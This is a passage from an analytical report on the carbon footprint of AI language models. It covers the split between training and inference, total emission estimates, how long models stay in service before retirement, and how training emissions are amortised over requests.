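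The claim has changed meaning as people have repeated it. Introl's *AI Inference vs Training Infrastructure*, an article by a company that installs data-centre equipment, applies the same range to the lifetime cost of an AI system in commercial use. It also reports that inference took a third of all AI computing in 2023 and half in 2025, and would take two thirds in 2026. Both statements can be true, because a business that licenses a finished model and runs it for years spends little on training, while the industry as a whole also pays to develop the model.

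Amazon's more recent description is closer to the lower figures. In an April 2025 letter to shareholders, quoted by the investment firm BOND, Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, wrote that training still accounted for a large amount of AI spending, but he expected inference to make up the overwhelming majority of costs in the future.

OpenAI's split does not settle the industry's share, because most AI chips work for someone else. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI used 10–15% of the world's AI computing at the end of 2025, and that the five largest developers together probably used less than half. Suppose that these five used 45% and devoted half of it to inference. If everyone else used 85% of their computing for inference, the industry's share would be:

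0.45 × 50% + 0.55 × 85% ≈ 69%

Even if everyone else did nothing but inference, its share would reach only 78%. It could exceed 80% if the five used much less of the world's computing, or if they have shifted strongly towards inference since 2025. A share of about half to three quarters therefore seems more realistic for 2025 and 2026. The 80–90% figure may well hold for a popular model when the analyst compares its use only with its final training run.

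### Running inference in order to train

To calculate these shares, a company must separate training from inference, which is increasingly difficult. Three kinds of work use a trained model to produce text, as a chatbot does, but their purpose is to build the next model.

Two of them, writing attempts for reinforcement learning and writing synthetic training data, came up in the account of Olmo 3.

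The newest case is AI research agents, which write code, start experiments and analyse the results for the company that built them. The Rundown AI, a newsletter, reported from OpenAI's data on its own use of such agents that experiments per active experimenter in August 2026 were at their highest since tracking began in January 2025. OpenAI's researchers also had more computing power by then, so it is unclear how much of the rise came from the agents. The newsletter notes that developers can use a new model internally before releasing it, and can spend heavily on running it.

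Suppose that a developer's electricity use consists of 100 units:

| Activity | Units | What the chips do | Purpose |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answering customers | 45 | Inference | Use |
| Writing attempts for reinforcement learning | 15 | Inference | Development |
| Writing synthetic training data | 5 | Inference | Development |
| Running research agents | 10 | Inference | Development |
| Adjusting weights, in experiments and final runs | 25 | Training | Development |

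In a hypothetical company, inference uses 75% of the electricity, but only 45% of the electricity goes to use of the models, because some inference is done for development. The company could report a rising share of inference while most of its electricity still goes into development.

A life-cycle assessment assigns emissions to the service that customers receive, so it requires the division by purpose. Sales of inference chips and measurements of processor activity in data centres show the division by activity. Forecasts of an "inference boom" often rely on such data, so they give little indication of how much of the computing serves customers.

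When research agents use a model to help develop its successor, an assessor can count their requests as use of the current model or as development of the successor. The first choice spreads the current model's training emissions over more requests, and the second gives the successor a larger initial footprint. An assessment that did both would count the same electricity twice.

Reasoning models move computing from training to use. This lowers training's share of the footprint, though total emissions may rise if the model has many users.

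### How large is the total?

The emissions from training and from use depend on AI's total footprint as well as on how it is divided. UNU-INWEH estimates that AI used about 93 terawatt-hours (TWh, billions of kWh) of electricity in 2025, slightly over a fifth of all data-centre electricity. It puts the resulting emissions at about 40 million tonnes of CO2e, assuming the world average carbon intensity of electricity, about 420 grams per kWh. The estimate covers only electricity, so it excludes chip manufacturing.

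The institute projects 158 million tonnes for 2030, assuming that data centres use 945 TWh and AI takes 40% of it. Dividing the emissions by AI's share of the electricity again gives about 420 grams per kWh, so the projection assumes that grids will be no cleaner in 2030 than they are now.

The electricity used for AI may not have the world's average carbon intensity. By the institute's figures, nearly half of all data centres are in the United States, where the grid's carbon intensity is 18% below the world average. But Ostrovsky reports that data centres increasingly generate their own power from gas, and that about 65% of their electricity now comes from non-renewable sources, compared with 57% for the American grid.

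Other estimates for 2025 are of similar size. In *The carbon and water footprints of data centers*, De Vries-Gao estimates 32.6 to 79.7 million tonnes. Companies do not report AI separately from their other computing, so he applied the general performance of their data centres to an estimate of AI's power demand. *Code, carbon, kilowatts* (2026), a study by the credit insurer Allianz Trade, counts hardware and buildings as well as electricity. According to GMA Network's *Data centers emitting more CO2 than thought*, the study puts emissions from all data centres in 2025 at 286 million tonnes, 57% above the International Energy Agency's estimate. Allianz Trade puts AI's share of data-centre electricity at 15–20%. If AI had the same share of emissions, it would account for 43 to 57 million tonnes.

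| Source | Year | AI's emissions (million tonnes) | Main assumption |
|---|---|---|---|
| UNU-INWEH | 2025 | 40 | World average grid, electricity only |
| De Vries-Gao | 2025 | 33–80 | AI runs in data centres of average performance |
| Calculated from Allianz Trade | 2025 | 43–57 | AI's share of emissions equals its share of electricity |
| UNU-INWEH | 2030 | 158 | AI's share of electricity doubles, grids stay the same |

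Forty million tonnes is about 0.1% of the world's CO2 emissions, but the figure is already out of date. Ostrovsky puts AI's power demand in mid-2026 at tens of gigawatts, comparable to New York State's peak of roughly 30. A constant demand of 30 gigawatts would use 263 TWh a year and, at 420 grams of CO2 per kWh, emit about 110 million tonnes.

Joshi, a climate and energy writer, finds in a November 2026 briefing that AI may already emit more over its life cycle than all international aviation, which emits over 500 million tonnes a year. That is several times the 110 million tonnes just calculated. Hardware emissions can't account for the difference if analysts spread them over the hardware's working life, since they typically add only about a tenth on an average grid. Counting every new chip and building in full in the year of construction would add much more during a boom, but the comparison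 with aviation still seems to overstate AI's current emissions.

Joshi's figures for planned projects are easier to check. Anthropic has ordered gas generators with a capacity of 1.7 gigawatts, which he expects to emit about 6 million tonnes a year. Running at full power all year, they would produce 14.9 TWh, which works out to about 400 grams per kWh, a reasonable value for gas. If they run only half the time, they will emit half as much. Joshi estimates that all of Anthropic's upcoming data centres could emit nearly 20 million tonnes a year, half of UNU-INWEH's total for all AI in 2025.

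### Are training emissions small next to other industries?

Masley, who writes about AI and the environment, argues in *Training AI models doesn't emit that much* that most public comparisons make training look worse than it is. Articles compare a training run with things one person does, such as driving a car for a year or taking a flight. Masley thinks training resembles manufacturing, because a company does it once and hundreds of millions of people use the result. He therefore compares it with making other popular products.

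His main example is the iPhone 16. He multiplies 230 million phones by about 52 kilograms of emissions each and gets 12 million tonnes for a year's production, or about 33,000 tonnes a day. Training GPT-4 emitted 15,000 tonnes, about as much as half a day of iPhone production. He assumes 80,000 tonnes for a current frontier model and equates this with three or four days of production, though it is closer to two and a half by his own figures.

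The arithmetic holds up for a single training run. Three of his other steps are weaker.

First, he understates development. He doubles GPT-4's figure to include "literally everything", because BLOOM's emissions doubled from 25 to 50 tonnes when its developers counted more of the life cycle. But those 50 tonnes cover only the final run, including idle power and hardware, and not the failed runs and experiments he assumes they include. The whole BLOOM project emitted about 124 tonnes, five times the original 25. Epoch AI's spending data imply a multiplier of 4 to 10 for current developers. Multiplying 80,000 tonnes by that range gives 320,000 to 800,000 tonnes, or 10 to 24 days of iPhone production. The upper end is probably too high for one model, since a company's research also benefits its other models.

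Second, the training emissions per user depend on which model Masley chooses. Dividing 80,000 tonnes by ChatGPT's 900 million weekly users gives 89 grams each, about half the emissions of making a compact disc. For Grok 4, the largest training run with a public estimate, he assumes the same number of users and gets 171 grams. But UNU-INWEH reports only about 30 million monthly visits to Grok after the model's release. Dividing Grok 4's training emissions by that number gives about 5 kilograms per visit, 30 times as much. The true figure is lower because people also use Grok inside the social network X, but a less popular model still has a much larger training footprint per user.

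Third, comparing training with flights makes its emissions look small for GPT-4 but not for newer models. Masley equates GPT-4's training with 38 full flights from San Francisco to Australia and estimates that people travelling to one large AI conference in Sydney would fill 50 such planes. At the same rate, his 80,000 tonnes would equal about 200 flights, twice the 100 needed to take everyone to the conference and back.

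*Hugging Carbon* (2026) estimates the emissions from training the models on Hugging Face, the main public platform for sharing them. It uses developers' own figures where they exist and otherwise estimates emissions from the amount of computation. The total is about what one small cement plant emits in half a year. This supports Masley's view of individual models, although the platform does not carry closed models from companies such as OpenAI and Anthropic, and these models are among the largest.

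A single training run can emit little compared with making a popular product, but the industry's development work as a whole emits about as much. In the example above, the five largest developers used 45% of the world's AI computing and devoted half of that to research and training. If emissions are proportional to computing, this work caused about 22% of AI's emissions. Applied to de Vries-Gao's range, that is 7 to 18 million tonnes in 2025, not counting anyone else's training, compared with 12 million tonnes for making a year's iPhones. Masley says his article is about individual models, and he expects all AI training together to reach whole percentage points of American electricity use within a few years.

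Masley's comparison also depends on how long phones and models last. A phone usually works for several years, whereas Masley describes models as lasting for months. If a developer trains a new frontier model every six months, each user is responsible for a new share of training emissions twice a year.

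## How long do language models stay in use?

Large AI companies typically keep a language model available for one to two and a half years, but the model may get most of its use within a few months. The product built on it can last much longer, because the company releases new models under the same product name. People use "lifetime" for all of these periods.

ChatGPT has been in service since November 2022, but OpenAI has changed the model behind it many times. Using the product's age as the model's lifetime would attribute to one model requests that its successors answered. The time from release to retirement is a better measure, but it gives a busy first month the same weight as a nearly idle last one. The useful lifetime, the period in which a model does a substantial share of its total work, matters most for carbon because training emissions are divided by requests, not months. It is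 also the hardest of these periods for outsiders to observe.

### From release to retirement

Providers publish retirement dates mainly for their APIs (application programming interfaces), through which customers' software sends requests. According to Anthropic's *Model deprecations*, when the company deprecates a model, it usually sets a retirement date and stops offering the model to new customers. Existing customers can keep using the model until that date, after which their requests fail.

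*AI モデルの廃止・停止日の一覧（OpenAI・Claude・Gemini）*, a page on the Japanese website oaoage, lists the latest retirement dates, which oaoage checked against OpenAI's, Anthropic's and Google's official pages on 29 November 2026. The table also includes two earlier Claude models, Opus 3 and Opus 4. The Opus 3 date comes from *Deprecation updates Opus 3*, an unofficial copy of an Anthropic statement, and the Opus 4 date comes from *Anthropic Has Been Interviewing Its Models Before Retiring Them*, a blog post by the developer Hong.

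| Model | Release | Retirement from the provider's API | Months |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 3 | March 2024 | 5 January 2026 | 22 |
| Claude Opus 4 | May 2025 | 15 June 2026 | 13 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 29 September 2025 | 30 November 2026 | 14 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | November 2025 | 22 January 2027 | 14 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | June 2025 | 1 December 2026 | 17 |
| GPT-5 | 7 August 2025 | 11 December 2026 | 16 |
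| o3 | 16 April 2025 | 11 December 2026 | 20 |
| GPT-4.1 | 14 April 2025 | 14 January 2027 | 21 |
| GPT-4o (August 2024 version) | 6 August 2024 | 14 January 2027 | 29 |

According to Hong, Anthropic had listed Sonnet 4.5 as active until at least late September 2026, a year after its release. It announced the retirement on 30 September, a year and a day after the release, and gave customers two months to move, which accounts for the model's 14 months in use. Opus 4.5 also got two months' notice about a year after its release. The website endoflife.date, which tracks when software goes out of support, shows that Anthropic gave the same notice for a Claude model it retired in November 2024.

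OpenAI gave six months' notice that it would retire GPT-5 and o3, and three months' notice for GPT-4o and GPT-4.1. It announced GPT-5's retirement ten months after releasing the model.

### Is availability getting shorter?

Bashir and colleagues list earlier models as staying in use for 13 to 25 months. The periods in the table range from 13 to 29 months, so there is no clear sign that models in general now go out of use sooner.

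OpenAI is retiring the four models in its rows within five weeks of each other, so the newer ones have shorter lives because they were released later. The drop from 29 months for a model released in August 2024 to 16 months for one released in August 2025 is therefore not evidence of a trend. Finding one would require following all the models released in a given year until the last was retired, which isn't yet possible for 2025.

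There are stronger signs that Anthropic's models are being retired sooner. The longest-lived of its models from March 2024, Opus 3 and Haiku 3, lasted 22 and 25 months, while the three models from 2025 in the table lasted 13 or 14. This comparison exaggerates the change because it sets the longest-lived older models against newer ones that Anthropic has already decided to retire. Anthropic may well have started retiring models soon after their first year, but these are too few models to establish that.

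### One model, several end dates

A model can disappear from one service while it keeps running in another. Sonnet 4.5 had at least three end dates:

| Service | Date | Months after release |
|---|---|---|
| Model menu of Anthropic's chatbot, claude.ai | 15 May 2026 | 7.5 |
| GitHub Copilot, a programming assistant | 1 September 2026 | 11 |
| Anthropic's API | 30 November 2026 | 14 |

The first date is from Hong and the second from GitHub (2026). GitHub dropped the newer Sonnet 4.6 from most of Copilot on the same day. Copilot users kept the same product, but with other models.

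Some models remain available after their official retirement. Google Cloud was due to offer Claude 3 Haiku until 23 August 2026, according to its *Model deprecations (MaaS)*, about four months after Anthropic stopped serving it. Opus 3 remained available to paying users of claude.ai after January 2026, and to others through the API on request. A retirement date therefore marks the end of general service in one place, and the model may still handle some requests after it.

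From 1 December 2026, Google sends requests for Gemini 2.5 Pro to Gemini 3.8 Flash instead of letting them fail, and charges the price of Gemini 3.8 Flash. A customer's logs may therefore still show the name Gemini 2.5 Pro after that model has stopped handling requests, and counting requests by the logged name would overstate how long it was in use.

### The six-week half-life

A model can be used through a given service only as long as the service offers it. The lowest recent estimate of how long use lasts comes from Vercel, a company that hosts web applications. In November, Cawley (2026) reported in *Teams are moving to new models almost as fast as labs release* that AI models had a half-life of six weeks in Vercel's data, with most traffic running on models less than two months old.

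A half-life is the time in which a quantity falls by half, so the meaning of a six-week half-life depends on the quantity measured. If it is a model's own traffic, a model that handles a million requests a day at its peak would handle half a million six weeks later and a quarter of a million after twelve. If it is the whole market's traffic, half of all requests would go to models released in the past six weeks. The two half-lives can differ, for instance when a new model quickly takes over most of the traffic and several old ones keep small, steady shares.

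Suppose the figure describes a model's own traffic, which peaks on the day of release and then halves every six weeks. The model would handle 75% of its lifetime traffic in the first 12 weeks and 94% in the first 24. By the time Sonnet 4.5 was retired after 14 months, or about ten half-lives, its traffic would have fallen to about a thousandth of its original level. Real traffic takes time to build up, so this example overstates early use, but it shows that a model can remain available long after most of its use has ended.

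The data come from Vercel's AI Gateway, a service that lets developers reach hundreds of models through one connection. An edition of Vercel's *AI Gateway Production Index* from earlier in 2026 drew on seven months of traffic from more than 200,000 teams. The sample is large, but the main attraction of a gateway is that it makes switching models easy, so the teams that choose one are probably readier to switch than most. Vercel sells the gateway, so it also benefits if people believe that everyone needs to switch.

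Heavy users dominate any figure based on traffic. Agents accounted for 59% of the gateway's tokens in the same edition, and high-volume workloads used more than 30 models on average. A team that divides its work among 30 models can move much of it from one model to another in an afternoon.

Prices also move this traffic quickly. In the *AI Gateway Production Index* (2026), published in July, open-weight models processed 29% of the gateway's tokens, up from 11% in April. One of them, GLM 5.2, was among the most used models two weeks after its release. Kitson (2026) reported in *Open weight models process majority of AI tokens for the first time* that open-weight models' share was 56% by August, and that the average price per token had fallen by 23%. The half-life figure came a few months after this shift, so it may partly reflect a one-time move to cheaper models.

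Turnover looks slower in Vercel's *AI model leaderboards* when usage is measured by teams instead of tokens. From mid-August to mid-November 2026, 10% of teams used Claude Haiku 4.5, a model from October 2025. Gemini 2.5 Flash, only weeks from its retirement, was the main model for 3.7% of teams, almost as many as for Anthropic's much newer Opus 5.5. Many small users evidently stay with a model that works, even while the largest users move most of the tokens to other models.

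a16z's *The Cinderella Glass Slipper Effect*, an analysis by a venture capital firm, followed users instead of traffic. Of the developers who started using Gemini 2.5 Pro at its launch in June 2025, almost 35% were still using it five months later. If they left at a constant rate, half of them were gone after about 3.3 months, or 14 weeks. With a half-life of six weeks, only 8% would have remained after five months. a16z presents this group as exceptionally loyal, and nearly all the developers who arrived that September or October soon left. The figures also say nothing about how much each developer used the model.

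Larger companies seem to switch less often. In an October 2026 survey of people who work on AI at companies with at least 100 employees, 47% said their company had replaced the model in a working application during the past year. Marshall (2026), in *Swapping AI models is easier said than done*, reports that 70% of this group said the change took a few weeks or more of extra engineering, 36% said it took more than a month, and 13% found it almost effortless. Some companies went back to the old model.

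A half-life of six weeks would mean almost nine halvings a year, which is hard to reconcile with companies that keep a model in place all year. The survey counts companies rather than requests, and a company can also adopt new models by building new applications. Even so, it shows that the gateway's pace is not typical of business use. Databricks, whose own gateway serves thousands of enterprises, still listed GPT-5 Nano by name in its usage chart in November 2026, 15 months after the model's release.

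Most users of consumer chatbots never choose a model, so when the provider changes the default, nearly all the traffic moves at once. The useful lifetime of a chatbot's main model is therefore roughly the time between changes of default. This could be longer or shorter than six weeks, depending on the provider's release schedule. The largest chatbots handle billions of requests a day, but the lifetimes of their models can't be estimated from developers' traffic.

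### Use in scientific papers

The longest record of how language model use rises and falls covers scientific research. Trišović (2026), in *The Shrinking Lifespan of LLMs in Science*, followed 62 language models through about 108,500 papers that cited them from 2019 to 2025. Because a paper can cite a model without using it, Trišović had another language model read the sentences around each citation. The study counted only papers whose authors had used the model to produce a result, for example by classifying documents, and excluded help with writing. About 22,500 papers met this standard.

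Trišović defines a model's lifespan as the time its yearly use stays at or above half its peak. If 1,000 papers use a model in its peak year, its lifespan runs from when use first reaches 500 papers a year until it drops below 500. To smooth out random variation, Trišović fits a curve shaped like an upside-down U to each model's yearly counts and measures the lifespan from the curve.

With each later release year, lifespans were 23% shorter. Over four years this adds up to a reduction of almost two thirds:

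0.77 × 0.77 × 0.77 × 0.77 ≈ 0.35

Newer models also reached peak use sooner. Models released in 2019 peaked after 4.0 years, those released in 2021 after 2.9 years, and those released in 2023 after 1.5 years. The decline in lifespans stayed between 22% and 23% when Trišović set the threshold at other fractions of the peak, and it was equally fast for large and small models. A model's release year predicted its lifespan far better than its size, design or whether its weights were open.

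The study had to leave out models whose use was still rising, because the width of a usage curve can be measured only after use has fallen. This excludes the most durable models and makes the measured lifespans too short. It could also create a false trend, because a recent model is included only if its use has already peaked. The effect is probably small, since 57 of the 62 models had a usable curve.

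A more serious weakness is that there is little data for the newest models. The study required three years of observed use and ended in 2025, so its latest models are from 2023, and each of these has only three yearly counts. A curve of this type passes exactly through any three points, so there is no way to judge how well it fits. When Trišović repeated the calculation using only models with a longer record, the trend weakened slightly but remained. The shortening among models released up to about 2022 therefore looks real. The models in the retirement table can't be used to test it, because they all came out after 2023.

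The main limitation for a carbon calculation is that a paper counts once whether its authors sent the model ten requests or ten million. Papers also appear months or years after the work, so the measured peak comes later than the real one. Because each model's lifespan is measured relative to its own peak, a very popular model can reach the end of its lifespan while it still answers more requests than a minor model ever did. Paper counts are good evidence that researchers abandon models faster than they used to, but an assessor can't use them to predict how many requests a commercial model will answer.

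### Why providers retire models that still work

Model weights do not wear out, so a ten-year-old copy of a model would give the same answers as on its first day. *Scrapyard AI* (Böhlen and Krishna, 2026), an essay about reusing old models, describes them as "economically discarded rather than technically useless".

One economic reason for retiring a model is that a newer one does the same work better or for less money. Providers often recommend a replacement from a lighter product tier. OpenAI directs users of GPT-4o, once its main model, to GPT-6 Luna, which also replaces GPT-5 Nano, the smallest GPT-5 model. Google replaces Gemini 2.5 Pro with a model from its faster and cheaper Flash line. Once most customers have moved, the old model brings in little revenue.

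A model that few people use still takes up hardware. To answer without a long delay, it has to stay loaded in the memory of accelerators that are switched on and ready. The provider needs at least one server running the model however few requests arrive, and usually several in case one fails. Anthropic says that it retires models "to ensure capacity for new model releases".

Suppose that the server draws 2 kilowatts just to stay ready, or 48 kWh a day:

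48,000 Wh ÷ 1,000,000 requests ≈ 0.05 Wh per request

48,000 Wh ÷ 1,000 requests = 48 Wh per request

This standby power adds little energy per request when a model gets a million requests a day, but at a thousand a day it adds 200 times the total energy of Google's median prompt to each request. An unpopular model also loses the benefit of batching, because few of its requests arrive at the same time. When chips are scarce, the provider loses even more in business, because the same server could be running a popular new model.

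Retiring a model also has drawbacks, many of which affect people other than its developer. Marshall's survey shows that customers have to test and adapt their software again, and researchers can no longer repeat a study with the model they used. Anthropic acknowledges both problems. It has committed to preserving the weights of its retired models for the long term and hopes to make past models publicly available again at some point. Storing a model's weights takes far fewer resources than keeping a server ready to run it.

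### Open-weight models have no retirement date

A developer that has published a model's weights can stop supporting the model and remove it from its own services, but it can't recall copies that others have downloaded. Trišović notes that free software lets researchers run an archived open-weight model indefinitely.

In their own project, Böhlen and Krishna used an open-weight model, Llama 4 Maverick, to describe satellite images of mines, and a proprietary model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, to evaluate the descriptions. Since 1 December 2026, Google has redirected requests for Gemini 2.5 Flash to a newer model, so the evaluation step can no longer run as they designed it. They can still run the description step with Llama, though they would have to find another host if their current one dropped the model.

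Open models can stay available indefinitely, but in Trišović's data, openness made no clear difference to how long scientists kept using a model, after adjusting for its year of release.

As with BLOOM, even the developer of an open-weight model can't count all of its requests, because each hosting company sees only its own traffic. Download counts are a poor substitute, because one copy may never be used while another serves a large company for years. The missing data is becoming more important, since open-weight models processed 56% of the tokens on Vercel's gateway in August 2026.

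## How much does a short life add to the footprint of each use?

A shorter life increases the footprint of each request because the emissions from training are spread over fewer requests. In an example with as many daily requests as ChatGPT handled in 2025, retiring a model after three months instead of two years raises the energy footprint of each request by about half. For a model with a twenty-fifth as many requests, the same change makes the footprint almost six times as large.

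### The amortised charge

The calculation needs three quantities: the training emissions T, the number of requests N that the model answers before it retires, and the emissions c from answering one request. Dividing T by N gives the amortised charge, which is each request's share of training:

a = T ÷ N

*Toward Sustainable Generative AI* (2025), a review of research on AI's carbon footprint, describes adding this charge to the emissions from answering as one possible way to compare products or policies. The footprint of a request is then a + c, and training's share of it is:

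f = a ÷ (a + c) = T ÷ (T + N × c)

Multiplying the top and bottom of the first form by N gives the second, so f is also training's share of the model's lifetime emissions. Mistral AI proposes the ratio of inference to life-cycle impacts as an indicator, and this ratio equals 1 − f.

Neither formula includes the model's lifetime in months, which matters only because more requests arrive over a longer period. A model that answers 2.5 billion requests a day for three months handles 228 billion, while one that answers 10 million a day for ten years handles only 37 billion. If both took the same energy to train, the training energy per request would be about six times as high for the longer-lived model.

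Husom, Nylund and Prillard (2026), in *Wasted large language models*, apply the European Union's rules on waste to language models. They call a model wasted if its developer uses a lot of energy to train it and then trains a successor before anyone has used the first model much. The charge measures this waste, and a model can count as wasted even if it stays available for years.

*Sustainability of TSFM Deployment and Pretraining* (2026) examines models that forecast time series rather than generate language. It also found that emissions depend more on how often users request a forecast than on how often the operator updates the model. A large pretrained model made up for its training emissions within a few months if it had many series to forecast or received frequent requests. When there were few series and requests were rare, a classical model had lower emissions over any realistic period.

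### Steady use

The following example is in energy, which keeps the choice of power grid out of it for now. Its inputs are illustrative. Training takes 45,000 MWh, the figure that Bashir and colleagues use for a frontier model. Each request takes 0.3 Wh, which lies between Google's and OpenAI's published figures. The model answers 2.5 billion requests a day, which was ChatGPT's entire traffic in mid-2025 and so is generous for a single model. Over 12 months:

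N = 2.5 billion × 365 ≈ 913 billion requests

a = 45 billion Wh ÷ 913 billion ≈ 0.049 Wh per request

f = 0.049 ÷ (0.049 + 0.3) ≈ 14%

| Requests per day | Months in use | Training charge (Wh) | Training and use (Wh) | Training's share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2.5 billion | 24 | 0.025 | 0.325 | 8% |
| 2.5 billion | 12 | 0.049 | 0.349 | 14% |
| 2.5 billion | 6 | 0.099 | 0.399 | 25% |
| 2.5 billion | 3 | 0.20 | 0.50 | 40% |
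| 100 million | 24 | 0.62 | 0.92 | 67% |
| 100 million | 12 | 1.2 | 1.5 | 80% |
| 100 million | 3 | 4.9 | 5.2 | 94% |

Halving a model's lifetime doubles the training emissions assigned to each request but doesn't change the energy used to answer it. The footprint of each request therefore rises by a percentage equal to training's share of it before the cut. That share grows with each halving, so later cuts add more. For the busier model, cutting the lifetime from 24 months to 12 adds 8%, from 12 to 6 adds 14%, and from 6 to 3 adds 25%.

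Belova, Kansal and colleagues (2026), in *An Alternative Trajectory for Generative AI*, use the same quantities to work out when a model's use has consumed as much energy as its training:

crossover time = T ÷ (requests per day × c)

For the busier model, the crossover comes after 60 days. With 100 million requests a day it comes after 1,500 days, or just over four years, which is longer than any of the commercial models with known retirement dates stayed in service. As long as use is steady, training's share depends only on the crossover time and the lifetime:

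f = crossover time ÷ (crossover time + lifetime)

The 45,000 MWh figure covers only the final training run. If the whole project used 5.6 times as much energy, as the Olmo 3 project did in GPU-hours, the busier model's crossover would move from 60 days to 336. Training's share would then be 79% after three months and 48% after 12. Heavier requests have the opposite effect. If every request were agentic and used 13 times as much energy, the crossover would fall to less than five days, and training's share after 12 months would be about 1%. A short life therefore adds proportionally most to the footprint of each request when requests are light and the model took a lot of development.

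### Use that fades

Steady use followed by a sudden end is a fair description of a chatbot's default model. Developers' traffic tends to fade instead. If the number of daily requests starts at its peak and halves at regular intervals, the lifetime total is:

N = starting requests per day × half-life ÷ ln 2

If requests to a model halve every six weeks, as reported for Vercel's gateway, the model answers only 42 ÷ ln 2 (about 0.69) ≈ 61 days' worth of requests at the starting rate, however long it stays available. If it starts at 2.5 billion requests a day, training adds 0.30 Wh to each request, about 50% of the total.

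When most requests come early in a model's life, its retirement date hardly matters. Training's share of the footprint is 56% after three months, and keeping the model for two years would lower it only to 50%. In the example with steady use, the same extension lowers it from 40% to 8%. Keeping a model available as its use declines therefore spreads the training emissions over few additional requests, and the provider has to keep a server running for them.

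This example is pessimistic because it combines ChatGPT's traffic with a half-life taken from a developers' gateway. A half-life of 14 weeks, which roughly fits the developers who adopted Gemini 2.5 Pro at its launch, would give 141 days' worth of requests and a training share of 30%.

An assessor without a full record of requests can still estimate N fairly well by multiplying the peak request rate by the model's lifespan in Trišović's sense, the time its use stays at or above half its peak. If use is steady and then stops, this product equals N. If use fades as above, N is 1.44 times the product, because some requests arrive after use has dropped below half its peak, so the estimate is about 30% too low. The error could be much larger for a model that many small users keep using for years after the large ones have left.

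### Training on one grid, answering on another

Belova and colleagues convert the example to carbon by multiplying the energy of training and the energy of use separately by the PUE and grid carbon intensity of the place where each happens. The carbon intensity of the grid that powers use can also change during the model's life. The next table shows the busier model after 12 months of steady use, assuming equal PUE and the two grids from the earlier training example.

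| Training grid (g per kWh) | Serving grid (g per kWh) | Training charge (mg CO2e) | Use (mg CO2e) | Training's share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 400 | 400 | 20 | 120 | 14% |
| 57 | 400 | 3 | 120 | 2% |
| 400 | 57 | 20 | 17 | 54% |
| 57 | 57 | 3 | 17 | 14% |

Training accounts for 2% to 54% of the carbon, although the energy and the number of requests are the same in every row. The row with the highest training share has one of the lowest totals, 37 milligrams, because the provider serves the model on clean power.

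The number of grams a short life adds to each request depends only on the carbon intensity of the training grid. Cutting the lifetime from 12 months to three adds 59 milligrams per request if that grid emits 400 grams per kWh, and 8 milligrams if it emits 57. Developers therefore gain more from training on clean power if they replace their models often.

Two models of the same size, Lucie 7B and OLMo 2 7B, illustrate the effect of the electricity source. Figures from Léobet and colleagues imply that training Lucie used about 520 MWh and that generating this electricity in France emitted about 11 tonnes. Training OLMo used 157 MWh, mostly in Texas, and emitted 52 tonnes. If each model answered a billion requests, each request's share of these emissions would be 11 milligrams for Lucie and 52 for OLMo. The gap is probably larger, because the OLMo figure covers only the GPUs and data-centre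 overhead, while Lucie's covers all the computing equipment.

### OLMo 2 7B: tens of billions of requests

Fernandez and colleagues apply the calculation to OLMo 2 7B and add a share of the hardware's embodied emissions. They find that the footprint per inference depends very strongly on how much people use the model until it has served at least tens of billions of requests.

The measurements come from Morrison and colleagues (2025), who simulated a service by sending 2,400 real chat prompts to a single H100 at different rates, but never offered the model as one. The emissions per request in the next table are their totals divided by 2,400, and the shares are calculated using the 52 tonnes for the final training run.

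| How requests arrive | CO2e per request (mg) | Requests until use equals training | Training's share after 1 billion | After 10 billion | After 100 billion |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| All at once, in large batches | 2.5 | 20.9 billion | 95% | 68% | 17% |
| 8 per second | 6.8 | 7.7 billion | 88% | 43% | 7% |
| 1 per second | 50 | 1.05 billion | 51% | 9% | 1% |

A model's lifetime matters more when it is served efficiently. In the bottom row, the GPU serves few users, so each request emits 50 milligrams, and its share of training emissions soon falls below that. In the top row, the training share falls below the emissions from answering only after 20.9 billion requests. The finding about tens of billions of requests therefore applies to a well-run service, and a badly run one reaches the same point much sooner only because it emits more per request.

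The three cases are much closer together when measured in GPU time. At the measured speeds, one H100 would take 24 years to answer enough requests to match the training emissions in the top row, 31 years in the middle row and 33 years in the bottom row. A service that kept 100 H100s busy would take about three to four months. GPU time is a more consistent measure because a busy GPU draws broadly similar power in training and in use.

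These figures exclude development experiments, which emitted another 65 tonnes for the institute's models in the 7-billion-weight class. Assigning all of that to OLMo 2 7B would raise the number of requests needed to match its training emissions from 20.9 billion to about 47 billion, though several models of that size benefited from the work. The simulation also leaves out processors, memory and idle time, so a real service would emit more per request and reach that match after fewer requests.

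Small models can need especially long use before the emissions from using them equal those from training. Developers often train them on far more text than their size would justify, because this improves the performance of a model that takes little computing power to run. Morrison and colleagues calculate that Meta's Llama 3.1 8B, with training emissions of 420 tonnes, would have to answer 276 billion batched requests to emit the same amount in use.

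### Training's share at different volumes

Bashir and colleagues calculated training's share for a frontier model at four levels of traffic to show how much a report misses when it leaves training out. The narrow boundary covers the final training run, and the wide one also includes research and development. Bashir and colleagues do not state the model's lifetime or the energy per request, but their shares fit 25 months of steady use at about 0.35 Wh per request, with a wide training total five times the narrow one. The last two columns apply these inferred inputs to a model retired after six months.

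| Requests per day | Bashir and colleagues, narrow | Bashir and colleagues, wide | After 6 months, narrow | After 6 months, wide |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 million | 94% | 99% | 99% | over 99% |
| 100 million | 63% | 89% | 88% | 97% |
| 2.5 billion | 6% | 25% | 22% | 58% |
| 10 billion | 2% | 8% | 7% | 26% |

A short life raises training's share of the footprint most for the busiest models. At 2.5 billion requests a day with the wide boundary, that share goes from a quarter to more than half. At 10 million requests a day it can barely rise, since it starts at 94% or more, but the training energy per request still quadruples, from about 6 Wh to 25 Wh with the narrow boundary. For little-used models, training's share is therefore a poor measure of how much early retirement adds to the footprint of each request.

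Bashir and colleagues say that errors in forecasting the lifetime matter most for popular models, and that the choice of boundary matters most for unpopular ones. This doesn't follow from their formula alone, because multiplying T by five has the same effect as dividing N by five, whatever the traffic. The claim could still be true in practice if the future use of popular models is harder to predict, but we can't tell that from their table.

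### A hundredfold gap between two reports

Two analysts can follow defensible rules and still assign very different amounts of the same model's training emissions to each request. Bashir and colleagues multiply three sources of disagreement. The choice of which emissions to count as training can change the total about fivefold, as it did for BLOOM. Energy use varies 6- to 25-fold between requests, which matters if one analyst divides the training emissions equally among requests and the other divides them by computing time. The assumed lifetime adds a factor of about two, since the models that Bashir and colleagues list stayed in use for 13 to 25 months.

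5 × 6 × 2 = 60

5 × 25 × 2 = 250

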